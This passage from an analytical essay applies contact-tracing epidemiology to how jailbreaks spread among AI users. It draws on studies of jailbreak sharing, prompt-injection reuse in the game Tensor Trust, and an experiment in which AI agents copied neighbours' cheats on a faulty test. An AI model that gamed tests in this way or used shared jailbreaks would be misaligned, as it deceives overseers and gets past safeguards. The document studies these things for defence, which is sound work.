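The 56% figure is also much lower than the simple formula gives. Hinch and colleagues used an R0 of 3.0 to 3.4, for which the formula requires 91% to 93% coverage. The difference is mostly due to other measures in their simulations. Whether or not they had the app, 80% of people with symptoms stayed at home with their households, and people over 70 continued to shield. When the epidemic grew faster, the app controlled it only if the household members of traced contacts also quarantined. For 56% coverage to be enough in the simple model, other measures would first have to bring the reproduction number down to about 1.3.

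Pollmann and colleagues were less optimistic about the same technology. They assumed that about 40% of infected people never had symptoms and were as contagious as everyone else. Hinch and colleagues had assumed 18%, and that these people were less than a third as contagious as those with relatively severe symptoms. In Pollmann and colleagues' standard case, with an R0 of 3 and 60% of people using the app, quarantining reported patients lowered R to 2.2, and the app lowered it by only another 0.3 to 0.5. With the same uptake, R fell below 1 if everyone also cut their contacts to 60% of normal.

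I think of these as disagreements about everything except the app.

A provider's filters and ordinary bans are its equivalents of self-isolation and shielding, since they stop some misuse without any tracing. The more misuse they stop, the less coverage tracing needs, so a coverage target means little without a description of the provider's other measures against misuse.

### What the app achieved in England and Wales

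Before the NHS COVID-19 app launched in England and Wales in September 2020, surveys suggested that 73.6% of potential users in the UK would be likely to install a contact-tracing app, according to the Big Data Institute. After the launch, about 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population there, used the NHS app regularly.

*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated in two ways how many cases the app prevented up to the end of December 2020. The first was a model of how the app worked, which combined the number of warnings sent (about 1.7 million), the share of warned users who later tested positive (about 6%), the timing of the warnings and how well people kept to quarantine. This gave 284,000 cases averted, with a plausible range of 108,000 to 450,000.

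The second was a statistical comparison of neighbouring local authorities. Areas where more people used the app also tended to be richer and more rural, and their residents may have been more careful anyway, so the researchers compared only neighbours with similar numbers of cases before the app existed. This gave an estimate of 594,000 cases averted, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000, compared with the 1.9 million cases that occurred. Each additional percentage point of uptake reduced cases by 0.8% according to the model and 2.3% according to the comparison.

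The higher estimate may include the effects of other precautions, because nobody assigned the app to some areas and withheld it from others. The lower estimate leaves out indirect effects, such as users keeping their distance because they knew the app was measuring it. Wymant and colleagues thought the true figure was probably between the two.

An accidental experiment supports the view that the NHS COVID-19 app itself made a difference. At the end of October 2020, its developers changed its settings, and it began sending 2.9 times as many warnings per case. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* that its effect then grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, and that the app averted about a million cases in its first year.

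Florian Gallwitz, a professor of media informatics whom AlgorithmWatch quotes, doubted that the warnings had much to do with infection. In Denmark, where the authorities recorded the figure directly, only 0.9% of people tested positive after a warning. Kendall and colleagues later found that in England and Wales, the odds of testing positive were always at least 2.4 times as high for recently warned users as for other users. Some of that gap could arise because warned people are more likely to take a test, but the gap is hard to reconcile with warnings that are no better than chance. However, several of the researchers who evaluated the app, including Fraser, had also produced the simulations that made the case for it.

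At 28% uptake and with random mixing, both people would have had the app in only about 8% of contacts. Only 72% of users who tested positive agreed to have their contacts warned, and Wymant and colleagues assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of onward transmission. Multiplying these figures together suggests that the app could prevent roughly 3% of transmission. A 3% cut in R, repeated over ten generations, leaves 26% fewer new cases in the tenth, so even this small effect could explain a reduction in cases of 13% to 24%. This calculation ignores the lockdown and the new variant that complicated the real epidemic, and Wymant and colleagues didn't try to estimate the app's effect on R.

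The evaluation is good evidence that low coverage can help, but it can't confirm the threshold. Uptake was between 24% and 32% in the middle half of local authorities, far below the levels at which the models predict an epidemic dies out. Most of the other evidence on tracing also comes from models. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions* (Pozo-Martin, Beltran Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 78 studies of contact tracing for COVID-19, of which 66 were mathematical models, 12 were observational and none was an experiment.

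### Estimating R0 for a jailbreak

Every critical coverage above depends on R0. Epidemiologists often infer R0 from how fast an outbreak grows. Hinch and colleagues used a case doubling time of 3 to 3.5 days and an average interval of 6 days between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If that interval is always the same, R0 is 2 raised to the power of the interval divided by the doubling time.

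A provider could try the same with a jailbreak by searching its stored prompts for each account's first use and measuring how quickly the number of accounts using it doubles. The interval is harder to measure because the provider would have to know who got the jailbreak from whom. If the number of accounts doubles every four days and the interval is six days, R0 is about 2.8 and the critical coverage is 90%. If the interval is two days, the same growth implies an R0 of 1.4 and a critical coverage of 62%.

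The growth curve could be misleading. If the provider improved its classifier, a jailbreak would seem to spread faster because the provider was detecting more of it. If the provider was already banning accounts, it would be measuring R instead of R0. And if a popular website published the jailbreak, thousands of accounts might adopt it in a week without passing it to each other, and the formula would still produce an R0, though one that is meaningless for tracing.

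The alternative is to calculate R0 from its parts. Pollmann and colleagues multiply the number of contacts a person has while contagious by the chance of infection at each contact. For a jailbreak, R0 would be the number of account holders who see it because of one user, multiplied by the share who then use it. Researchers could estimate the number by observing the chat groups where people trade jailbreaks, and the share by comparing a group's size with the number of accounts that start using the jailbreak after someone posts it there.

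But the average could hide large differences between users. Suppose one user in fifty posts the jailbreak to a group of 1,000 account holders, a tenth of whom use it, while the other 49 pass it to nobody. R0 is then 2, and the formula for random mixing would require 81% coverage. Yet containment depends almost entirely on whether the provider can observe the one user who passes the jailbreak to a hundred accounts.

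## How jailbreaks pass between users, and how hubs change the threshold

The random-mixing formula assumes that users pass a jailbreak to one another, and that no user passes it to far more accounts than the others do. Records of how people share jailbreaks only partly support the first assumption and mostly contradict the second.

### What the public records contain

Shen and colleagues found 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online by 803 posters during ChatGPT's first year, from December 2022 to December 2023. Most of the posters, 632 of them, posted a jailbreak only once. But 28 kept revising and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The busiest shared 36 across three Discord servers. If the prompts of these 28 didn't overlap, about 3% of the posters supplied 18% of the collection.

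Jailbreak prompts differed more in how far they spread than in the effort behind them. Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 groups with similar wording, which they call communities. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts, and a typical small group came from two posters, appeared in two places and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest groups averaged 24 posters, seven places and 208 days.

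Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites, apparently because Discord members had asked each other not to post them publicly. From September 2023, the websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks collected.

These findings cover only the posting of prompts. They don't measure how many people read a prompt, tried it on a model or taught it to someone else, which is what determines R0.

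A second dataset fills only part of the gap. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from 2023 to test whether detectors keep up with new jailbreaks. They used real votes from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users rated prompts, to determine when jailbreaks went "viral", but they simulated the daily use of those jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks, as if half the users were novices who favour the prompts with the most votes and half were experienced users who favour the ones gaining votes fastest. They also discarded the votes from before each prompt's peak, which an epidemiologist would need to estimate R0.

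The ordinary requests are real chatbot traffic from a collection called WildChat. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among these requests, or roughly one in 365, by checking the prompts that had produced toxic answers. That is far too few to follow a jailbreak from person to person. The researchers would have preferred to test on providers' own traffic, but considered this infeasible for privacy reasons.

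### A game that recorded who received what

An online game, Tensor Trust, provides the closest thing to a measured chain of transmission. Each player has a virtual bank account guarded by a language model, and tries to get other players' models to grant access to theirs. The attacks are prompt injections, inputs that override a model's instructions. Like jailbreaks, they are plain text that anyone can copy. The game shows players the full text of every attack on their account, so its records include information that AI providers lack about who received which text, when, and whether it worked.

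Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed all 563,349 attacks from June 2023 to February 2024. For each text a player received, they picked up to five comparison texts that had gone to similar players in the previous 24 hours but never reached that player. Within a week, players used against someone else 10.0% of the texts that had beaten their own defence, 0.72% of the received texts that had failed, and 0.03% of the comparison texts. When players reused a successful text within two weeks, they did so within a day 81% of the time.

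Chen and colleagues tested whether victims and attackers got their texts from the same chat group. They looked at the attacker's other texts, which the victim had never received, and found that victims used them no more often than the comparison texts. This is good evidence against a general shared source, although an attacker could still have posted one particular text somewhere that the victim read.

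People do learn attacks by encountering them, but the chains in the game were short. In 3,896 cases, a player used a text after receiving it, and in 18% of those cases the sender had also received it from someone else. This ratio suggests that each player who picked up a text passed it to only about 0.18 others who then used it. The estimate is rough because it counts only exact copies and because players were attacking each other, not trying to teach. Still, it is far below 1, so the texts would not have kept spreading by this route alone.

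Evidence from the game also suggests that many users invent their own methods. In 48% of successful attacks that tricked the model into granting access directly, the attacker was the first to submit the text and had received nothing similar before. Copying was concentrated among players who already attacked often. Receiving a successful text instead of a failed one raised the chance of reuse by 17.4 percentage points for players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, and by 0.4 points for those who had made none. Of the 3,244 players who attacked anyone, only six began with a text they had received.

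If AI users are similar, containment depends on coverage of the minority who are interested in jailbreaks. A provider that stores content for 95% of its accounts could have much lower coverage of that minority, or higher, and you couldn't tell which from the overall figure.

### Contagion or broadcasting

A jailbreak can spread by contagion, where each user who takes it up may pass it to others, or by broadcasting, where many users take it from the same post and pass it to nobody. The 2023 records look to me like a mixture of the two, but mostly broadcasting, because a few texts reached many places and most posters never posted a jailbreak again.

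Pure broadcasting has no critical coverage. Suppose a post leads 1,000 accounts to use a jailbreak and none of them passes it on. A provider that monitors half of all accounts can find about 500 of these users by searching for the jailbreak's text, and one that monitors 80% can find about 800. At any level of coverage, monitoring another 1% of accounts finds about ten more users. Finding some users doesn't prevent the others from using the jailbreak, because they all got it from the post, but the users a provider misses don't start new chains.

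A provider would therefore want to know which process it is facing. The growth curve is weak evidence, because a popular post and contagion that reaches a large chat group can both cause a sudden jump.

Small changes in wording may be more informative. If people edit a jailbreak before passing it on, each new account's version should resemble one that another account used shortly before, whereas if everybody copied one post, the versions should all resemble the post and not each other's edits. This comparison only works if people edit the text, but in Tensor Trust 64% of reused texts matched the received attack character for character.

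Reddit's closure of its ChatGPT jailbreak forum in late 2025 offers another test. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the forum's users were moving to Discord servers. If the forum had been broadcasting jailbreaks to many accounts at once, the number of accounts trying them for the first time should have dropped after the closure, at least until the new servers filled up. If jailbreaks had been spreading by contagion between accounts, first uses would have continued. OpenAI could in principle have checked this in its stored prompts, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

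### A controlled experiment with AI agents

Experimenters can test for contagion directly by controlling what each participant sees. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this with AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete.

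In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 others that submitted honest code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where the planted honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

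Not all of this cheating came from the planted cheater. Without the planted agents, each network had 191 members, so 11% is about 21 agents, yet the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Some agents had cheated before any neighbour did, and Vaid ran a further experiment to find out why. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14% of the time, even though nobody had shown them how, while only 2 of 314 agents with an empty record did. Similarly, if an AI platform's model starts refusing a popular kind of request, many users may look for a way around the refusal in the same week. Their jailbreaks would look like an outbreak even if no one had copied anyone else.

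The spread of cheating also depended on the task and the model. On a second programming problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. In a smaller experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials, even when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

These agents are a poor stand-in for accounts. They were all copies of one OpenAI model, stuck on the same impossible task, whereas account holders want different things and mostly have no use for a jailbreak. Vaid also fixed the contacts in advance and recorded them all. One customer can run hundreds of agents through a single account, so a provider might see an outbreak like this one as a single case. The experiment shows that misbehaviour can pass between neighbours under controlled conditions, but it can't be used to estimate R0 for people.

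One of its findings probably carries over to them. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but the code stayed visible, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Similarly, banning a person who has posted a jailbreak doesn't remove the post.

### What hubs do to the threshold

To see why unequal numbers of contacts matter, imagine a large population in which one account in a thousand is a hub with 200 contacts and every other account has four. Contacts form at random, and a user has a 10% chance of passing the jailbreak to each contact. The average account has 4.2 contacts and would pass the jailbreak to 0.42 others, so judging by the average alone, the jailbreak seems certain to die out.

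In fact it spreads, because the accounts it reaches are not average. A hub has fifty times as many contacts as an ordinary account, so the jailbreak is fifty times as likely to reach it, and it then passes the jailbreak to about twenty others. If k is an account's number of contacts and angle brackets mean the average over all accounts, an account that the jailbreak has reached has on average

κ = ⟨k(k − 1)⟩ / ⟨k⟩

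further contacts. The "− 1" leaves out the contact through which the jailbreak arrived. Here κ is 12.3, so R0 is 10% of that, or 1.23. If coverage is random, the formula from the simplest model requires 50% of accounts.

Bianconi and colleagues derive a version in which coverage can depend on the number of contacts. They split κ into a part from uncovered accounts, κN, and a part from covered ones, κT. If p is the chance of transmission at each contact, the outbreak dies out when

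pκN + p²κNκT < 1

If the provider covers only the hubs, which are 0.1% of accounts, then κN is 2.9, κT is 9.5, the left-hand side is 0.56, and R falls to 0.68. This is enough to contain the jailbreak, which would require covering half of all accounts if the provider didn't target hubs.

This works because hubs pass the jailbreak to other hubs. Each hub passes it to about twenty accounts, of which an average of 0.95 are hubs, so spread between hubs is nearly enough to sustain the outbreak by itself. When the provider monitors both a hub and the hub it passes the jailbreak to, it can stop the second before it reaches another twenty accounts.

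With larger hubs, the threshold can vanish. Network scientists often describe very unequal networks with a power law. In the version that Rizi and colleagues use, people with 200 contacts are an eighth as common as people with 100, and the same ratio holds for every further doubling. As such a network grows, its largest hubs grow too, κ rises without limit, and the chance of transmission needed for an epidemic shrinks towards zero. Random coverage only multiplies that chance by a fixed number, such as 1.24 at 50% coverage or 1.95 at 80%, so a chance that is already almost zero stays almost zero.

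Both groups of researchers calculated how much it helps to cover the best-connected people first. Bianconi and colleagues used the real friendship network of Livemocha, a language-learning website, with about 104,000 members and two million links. Rizi and colleagues generated networks of 10,000 people with ten contacts each on average. In some of these networks, people had fairly equal numbers of contacts, while in others the numbers followed the power law.

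| Network and coverage | Threshold measured as | No coverage | Random coverage | Best-connected first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livemocha, about 40% | Chance of transmission at each contact | 0.3% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Generated, fairly equal contacts, 80% | Contacts to whom an average person would transmit | 1 | about 2 | 4 |
| Generated, power law, 80% | Contacts to whom an average person would transmit | near 0 | near 0 | above 5 |

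On Livemocha, prioritizing the best-connected members for coverage raised the threshold about 17-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for random coverage. In the power-law networks, random coverage left the threshold near zero but still made epidemics considerably smaller.

These calculations rest on assumptions that favour tracing. Bianconi and colleagues assume that tracing is perfect and immediate, and both groups assume that somebody knows who the best-connected people are. The second assumption may matter less than it seems. Bassolas, Santoro and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising the mitigation of epidemic spreading through targeted adoption*, tried a method that needs no map of the whole network. It starts with the best-connected person, then repeatedly adds a contact of someone already covered, favouring those who have several covered contacts. They tested it on 168 networks built from real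 contact data. In 85% of the networks, the method cut the peak of infections by 30% with less than 30% coverage, while random coverage needed about 50% for the same result.

A provider could try to copy this by starting from a known hub and also storing prompts from the customers most closely connected to it. It would first have to find the hub, and traffic and spending are misleading guides. The customer with the most traffic may be a bank whose software never passes a jailbreak to anyone, and someone who writes many jailbreaks may need only a cheap subscription to test them.

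### Tracing back to a hub

A provider can use backward tracing to find hubs without knowing in advance where they are. In the imaginary population, an account picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being a hub, and a random contact of that account has a 4.8% chance. If the provider starts from a case and traces back to the account that passed on the jailbreak, it reaches a hub 77% of the time.

A hub is more likely to catch the jailbreak and then passes it on to more accounts, any of which could be where the provider starts tracing. *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (Kojaku, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2020) shows that these two effects multiply, so the chance of reaching a particular person by tracing backward grows roughly with the square of that person's number of contacts.

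With their method, tracers don't need to know who infected whom. They can list the contacts of all detected cases and isolate whoever appears most often. The method also works for gatherings, such as the church event in South Korea that led to more than 5,000 COVID-19 cases, over half the country's total at the time. A chat group resembles a gathering. If investigators could ask twenty users where they had found a jailbreak, fifteen might name the same group. A provider's records don't show where users found a jailbreak, so the provider would have to get this information from public posts or from the users.

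Juul and Strogatz (2022), in *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing*, accept that backward tracing tends to find hubs, but show that it isn't always "profoundly more effective" than forward tracing, as Kojaku and colleagues had concluded. Kojaku and colleagues simulated whole epidemics first, then isolated some people and assumed that everyone further down their chains of infection would have stayed healthy, though many would have caught the disease from someone else. When Juul and Strogatz simulated the epidemic and the tracing together, each isolation prevented about two infections instead of about twenty. In a version modelled on COVID-19, where people are infectious before they have symptoms, each isolation prevented about one infection, and backward tracing did slightly worse than forward tracing.

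Their criticism applies more strongly to jailbreaks. Somebody who misses a deleted post can easily find the same text elsewhere. A post also probably gets most of its readers soon after it appears, so most of the transmission may be over by the time the provider traces a case back to the poster. Finding the poster can still lead investigators to other readers, and it may prevent further posts. But 79% of the posters in the 2023 data shared a jailbreak only once, so the prevented posts would come mainly from people like the 28 who kept sharing them for months.

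### Hubs that hold no account

The hubs discussed so far are accounts that a provider could cover, but many real hubs are not. Open Measures, which monitors fringe websites, found that people who trade jailbreaks gather mainly on 4chan, Discord and Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. A Telegram channel is not an account with an AI provider, so it would remain outside the provider's coverage even if the provider covered every account in its deployment base. The person who runs the channel may have an account, or may only repost what others have written.

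Such a hub limits what tracing can achieve. Suppose a forum leads 50 new accounts a week to use a jailbreak, and each case causes an average of 0.5 further cases among other accounts. R is below 1, so no chain lasts long, but the forum keeps starting new ones. The total settles at 50 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 100 cases a week. Perfect tracing between accounts could at best reduce it to 50, because the forum has no account to which the provider could trace the remaining cases. Epidemiologists face the same problem when travellers keep bringing in a disease from abroad.

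It also removes most of the benefit of covering hubs first, which came from stopping transmission between hubs. Jailbreaks often move between hubs when somebody copies a prompt from a Discord server to a website, which requires no AI account at either end.

For a public forum, the provider can take the simpler step of reading it. An employee who finds a jailbreak there gets its text without monitoring any accounts, and can then search for it in the prompts the company still holds. The host decides whether to remove the post, and Reddit's closure of its forum suggests that readers may move elsewhere.

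Providers can monitor jailbreak use on some prompt-sharing websites but not others. Shen and colleagues noticed that by late 2023 people were bundling jailbreaks with a model and offering them as a service on these sites. If the site gets its model through a provider's API, it is a customer, and its one account carries the traffic of everyone who uses the jailbreak there. The provider can study that traffic if it stores it, and can cut off the whole service at once. If the site runs a model that anyone can download, the provider sees none of the traffic.

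Account monitoring reaches resellers of access better than it reaches other hubs, because resellers can't operate without accounts. But if a reseller's customers have also learned a jailbreak, they can still use it with their next supplier after the reseller is suspended.

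## Spread that the provider does not see

A reseller's customer who takes a jailbreak to another provider disappears from the first provider's records. The provider can also miss spread on its own service. Some accounts use a jailbreak without ever triggering a flag (anything that makes the provider look at an account, such as an automated alert or a complaint). Others trigger a flag, but their holders share the jailbreak before the provider acts.

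A better classifier would help with accounts that trigger no flag, and faster investigation would help with users who share early. Neither would do much about misuse that spreads through a private chat group or another company's AI model. The simplest model of tracing assumed that most of these problems did not occur. Epidemiologists have had to drop similar assumptions because people infect others without symptoms, before being isolated, and after arriving from places where the disease is still spreading.

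### Transmission before the first symptom

The respiratory disease SARS killed about 800 people in 2003 before health workers contained it. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) asked which diseases health workers can stop by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. They found that θ (theta), the share of transmission that comes from people who don't yet have symptoms or never develop them, mattered as much as R0.

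If health workers isolated everybody perfectly at the first symptom, each case would still infect R0 × θ others. Isolation alone therefore works only if θ is below 1/R0, the limit that Scarabel and colleagues later extended to isolation by any route. If isolation prevents only a share ε of the transmission after symptoms appear, then

R = R0(1 − ε + εθ)

Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities for four diseases. The last column gives 1/R0 for the highest R0 in each range.

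| Disease | R0 | θ | Isolation alone needs θ below |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | under 11% | 25% |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | up to 20% | 10% |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30% to 50% | 5% |
| HIV | up to about 5 | 80% to 100% | 20% |

SARS was the easiest to control because the amount of virus in patients peaked five to ten days after they fell ill, which left time to isolate them. Smallpox would probably need tracing as well as isolation. Influenza would be very difficult to control even if isolation and tracing were 90% effective. Fraser and colleagues thought tracing the contacts of AIDS patients would have done little to control HIV in the early years, though they didn't consider backward tracing.

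For accounts, the counterpart of θ is the share of transmission that comes from accounts the provider never flags or happens before it acts on the others. Suppose the provider flags 60% of cases by itself and suspends those users after they have done half of their sharing. The unflagged 40% cause 40% of transmission, and the flagged users' early sharing causes another 30%, so θ is 70%. With an R0 of 2, flags and suspensions reduce R only to 1.4. If suspension prevents only two thirds of a user's later sharing, R is 1.6.

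A jailbreak's place in the table depends on how soon its users share it. In the online game Tensor Trust, players who reused an attack that had beaten them usually did so within a day. If people share jailbreaks that quickly, θ will be closer to the figure for HIV than to that for SARS, unless the provider acts within hours.

A provider has more control over θ than a health authority does, because it decides what counts as a symptom. Fraser and colleagues note that θ for smallpox depends on whether doctors isolate patients at the first fever or wait for the rash. A provider can similarly flag accounts earlier by making its classifiers more sensitive, but its investigators will then have more false alarms to check.

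A provider could also measure θ. Fraser and colleagues recommend estimating it from the first few hundred cases of an outbreak, by counting how many people caught the disease from somebody without symptoms. Once a provider knows the text of a jailbreak, it can search stored prompts for earlier uses and count how many of those accounts it had already flagged. This gives the share it detects among accounts whose content it stores. The share across the whole deployment base is probably lower, since the provider has less evidence where it stores nothing.

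The trend in θ can be misleading. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* that θ may rise during an outbreak because interventions are working. Suppose unflagged accounts cause 40 of 100 new cases and flagged accounts cause the other 60. If the provider starts suspending flagged accounts sooner, so that they cause only 10, the unflagged accounts' share rises from 40% to 80%, although they still cause 40 cases.

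### The minimum detection share

In Fraser and colleagues' simulations, health workers quarantine a patient's contacts, but they trace a contact's own contacts only after that contact develops symptoms. One infected person without symptoms can therefore prevent them from finding anyone further down the chain. *To trace or not to trace* (de Meijere, Pugliese and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more powerful kind of tracing, in which tracers start again from every case they find and can follow contacts in either direction.

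In their model, each person has n contacts on average, and an infected person infects each susceptible contact at a rate τ. Without tracing, an infection can end in two ways. A share q of infected people come to light by themselves, for instance because they seek treatment. They stop infecting others and start helping the tracers. The rest recover without anyone noticing, and play no part in tracing. (The paper calls q "tracing coverage", but it corresponds to the detection share.)

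While a detected person is helping, the tracers reach each of that person's infected contacts at a certain rate, and those people stop infecting others and start helping too. Helpers drop out at a rate a. The unit of time is the average length of an infection without tracing, and R0 is τ(n − 2), where subtracting two roughly allows for contacts who are already infected. The outbreak dies out if the tracing rate is above

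(a + R0)(R0 − 1) / F, where F = [R0(nq − 1) + 1 − q] / (nR0)

As q falls, F falls with it and the required rate rises. F reaches zero at the minimum detection share:

q_min = (R0 − 1) / (nR0 − 1)

Below q_min, tracing cannot contain the spread, however fast it is. With five contacts per case, q_min is 11% for an R0 of 2 and 14% for an R0 of 3.

The next table uses an R0 of 2, five contacts and a = 1. To convert rates into times, it assumes that an untraced account keeps using and sharing a jailbreak for ten days on average. The last column, derived from the model's equations, gives the number of cases that tracing has to find for each case found without it.

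| Detection share | Required tracing rate | Average time to reach a contact | Traced cases per case detected by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.75 | 2.7 days | 1.3 |
| 60% | 6.8 | 1.5 days | 2.1 |
| 20% | 37.5 | 6.4 hours | 6.3 |
| 12% | 375 | 38 minutes | 10.4 |
| 11.1% | No rate is enough | – | 11.3 |

At the threshold, tracing has to find about 56% of all cases in this example, whatever the detection share. When fewer cases are detected without tracing, each one must lead the tracers to more of the others. But tracing cannot continue through a case that ends unnoticed, because the tracers never learn who that person's contacts were. At a detection share of 11%, even instant tracing from each detected case can only just find the required 56% before it runs out of people to follow.

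A provider that noticed one account out of twelve, as in the chat group example, would have a detection share of about 8%. If the accounts had passed the jailbreak to one another instead of copying it from one post, that share would be below the minimum for either value of R0. Stored prompts would help, because a provider may still be able to trace through an account that stopped using the jailbreak last week. In the epidemic model, tracing can't go through people who have recovered unnoticed. With a long enough history, the true minimum for covered accounts could therefore be lower than the formula gives.

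The minimum also depends on the number of contacts, n. With an R0 of 2, raising n from five to 20 lowers the minimum from 11% to 2.6%, because each detection can set off a longer chain of tracing. For a jailbreak, n would be the number of other account holders a user could exchange it with, which a provider is unlikely to know.

de Meijere and colleagues also study reluctant contacts, who respond only after hearing from two detected people. The minimum then becomes 2(R0 − 1)/(nR0 − 2), or 25% for an R0 of 2 and five contacts. A provider would face something similar if it acted on an account only after connecting it with two known cases. Such a rule would protect some innocent customers from a mistaken link, but the provider would have to detect more than twice as many cases without the help of tracing.

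All of these results assume that people's contacts stay the same during the outbreak, that people are infectious as soon as they are infected, and that a detected case infects nobody else. The last assumption is the most doubtful for jailbreaks. The formulas are therefore more useful for showing how detection and speed trade off than for setting a target for a real provider.

### What slow tracing costs

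Eames and Keeling's influential 2003 model assumes that tracing is much faster than the disease, which is reasonable for many sexually transmitted infections because they can last for months. With an R0 of 2, five contacts, a = 1 and full detection, the required tracing rate is only 1.25 under their formula. It is 3.75, three times as high, under de Meijere and colleagues' formula, which does not make this assumption.

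The difference arises because infected contacts keep infecting others until tracers reach them, so slow tracers have a growing number of people to find. The required rate also rises faster with R0 when tracing is slow. It is proportional to R0 − 1 when tracing is very fast, but to R0(R0 − 1) when tracing is slow, in which case going from an R0 of 2 to an R0 of 3 triples it.

Keeping records for longer helps only to a limited extent. In the model, a detected person is useful to the tracers for a limited time, set by a. A provider could keep a banned account's records indefinitely, which corresponds to an a of zero and lowers the required rate at full detection from 3.75 to 2.5. For a jailbreak that people use for ten days on average, the provider would then have four days to reach each contact instead of 2.7. With an R0 of 3, it would have only 32 hours, even with permanent records.

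COVID-19 spread fast enough that delays of a few days mattered. The review *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing* summarises a model by Kretzschmar and colleagues in which distancing had already lowered R to 1.2, and 40% of transmission happened before symptoms. Immediate testing and tracing with full coverage lowered R to 0.8. If people waited three days or more for a test, even perfect tracing couldn't bring R below 1. Another review, *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, covered 18 modelling studies and also found that prompt, thorough tracing could stop the disease, while slower tracing could only slow it. Its 14 observational studies also favoured tracing, but the review rated that evidence as very low in certainty.

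An accidental test of delayed tracing occurred in England in September 2020, when 15,861 positive results failed to reach the contact-tracing system on time. Researchers disagree about how much harm the delay did. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases*, a 2026 review, reports that Fetzer and colleagues found the delay was associated with more infections and deaths. In *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023) studied the people whom the delayed cases had named as contacts. These contacts had about 10% higher odds of going to hospital within 14 days, but the next round of contacts showed no increase in admissions. The study could include only contacts whom patients reported, so it would miss infections among strangers. The harm that a delay does in practice is therefore much less certain than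 it appears in the models.

### Why one model requires 11% and another 81%

For an R0 of 2, the random-mixing formula requires the provider to cover 81% of accounts, while de Meijere and colleagues' formula can be satisfied with a detection share just above 11%. The two figures measure different things, so they don't conflict.

In the random-mixing model, coverage limits which contacts the provider can trace. In de Meijere and colleagues' model, by contrast, tracers can reach any infected contact of a known case, and each case they find leads them to more, so they can find people who would never have been detected on their own. Good tracing can therefore largely make up for low detection, but not for low coverage in the same way.

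If a provider covers half of all accounts and R0 is 2, each uncovered case leads to one new uncovered case on average. R would therefore be 1 even if the provider instantly detected and stopped every covered case. With less coverage, the jailbreak could keep spreading among uncovered accounts alone. A provider that covers every account but detects only 12% of cases without tracing could in principle contain the same jailbreak, but it would have to reach each contact in well under an hour.

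A provider therefore needs to know both its coverage and its detection share. A provider that stored everything would have full coverage, but its detection share could still be too low to contain the spread if its classifiers missed most uses of the jailbreak.

### When cases outrun the investigators

The discussion so far has assumed that tracing works equally well however many cases there are, but investigators have limited time. Suppose a team can handle 20 cases a week, and every case lasts one week. Each case the team handles leads to 0.9 new cases on average, and each case it has no time for leads to 2. If 21 cases are active, the number falls to 20, 18 and 16 over the following weeks, and the outbreak dies out. If 23 are active, the number grows to 24, 26, 30, 38 and 54.

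In the simplest model, outbreaks slightly above and slightly below the threshold looked much the same for a long time. With limited capacity, they still look the same at first but can end very differently. Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2021) simulated a disease among ten million people in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*. Half of the people had only weak symptoms when infected. Health workers could test 1,000 people a day and quarantined the neighbours of each known case. At an R0 of 2.3, they suppressed the outbreak. Once R0 passed about 2.5, containment failed and roughly half the population eventually caught the disease.

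The simulations produced almost no intermediate outcomes. At an R0 of 2.7, testing and tracing initially held R only slightly above 1, so cases grew slowly. When the number of people waiting for a test exceeded the daily limit, patients waited longer and infected more people, which made the queue longer. Cases then grew faster than exponentially because R was rising. Without testing or tracing, total infections rose gradually as R0 rose above 1. Raising the testing limit tenfold did not remove the jump in total infections.

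Cases in Italy's second wave of COVID-19 also grew slowly at first and then faster than exponentially, while the share of positive tests rose. Scarselli and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, but changes in behaviour or other factors could also have accelerated the spread.

A sudden influx can push tracing over its limit even if R is safely below 1 beforehand. Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021), in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, modelled a country the size of Germany in which tracers reached 66% of a known case's contacts. They added 4,000 infected people, most of them within a week, to represent holidaymakers coming home. Tracers who could handle 718 new cases a day brought the outbreak back under control, but those with a limit of 470 did not. Repeated smaller influxes could also exceed the limit. The larger team could handle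 a single influx of 3,331 cases, but failed after the third if one came every three months, and after the second if one came every six weeks.

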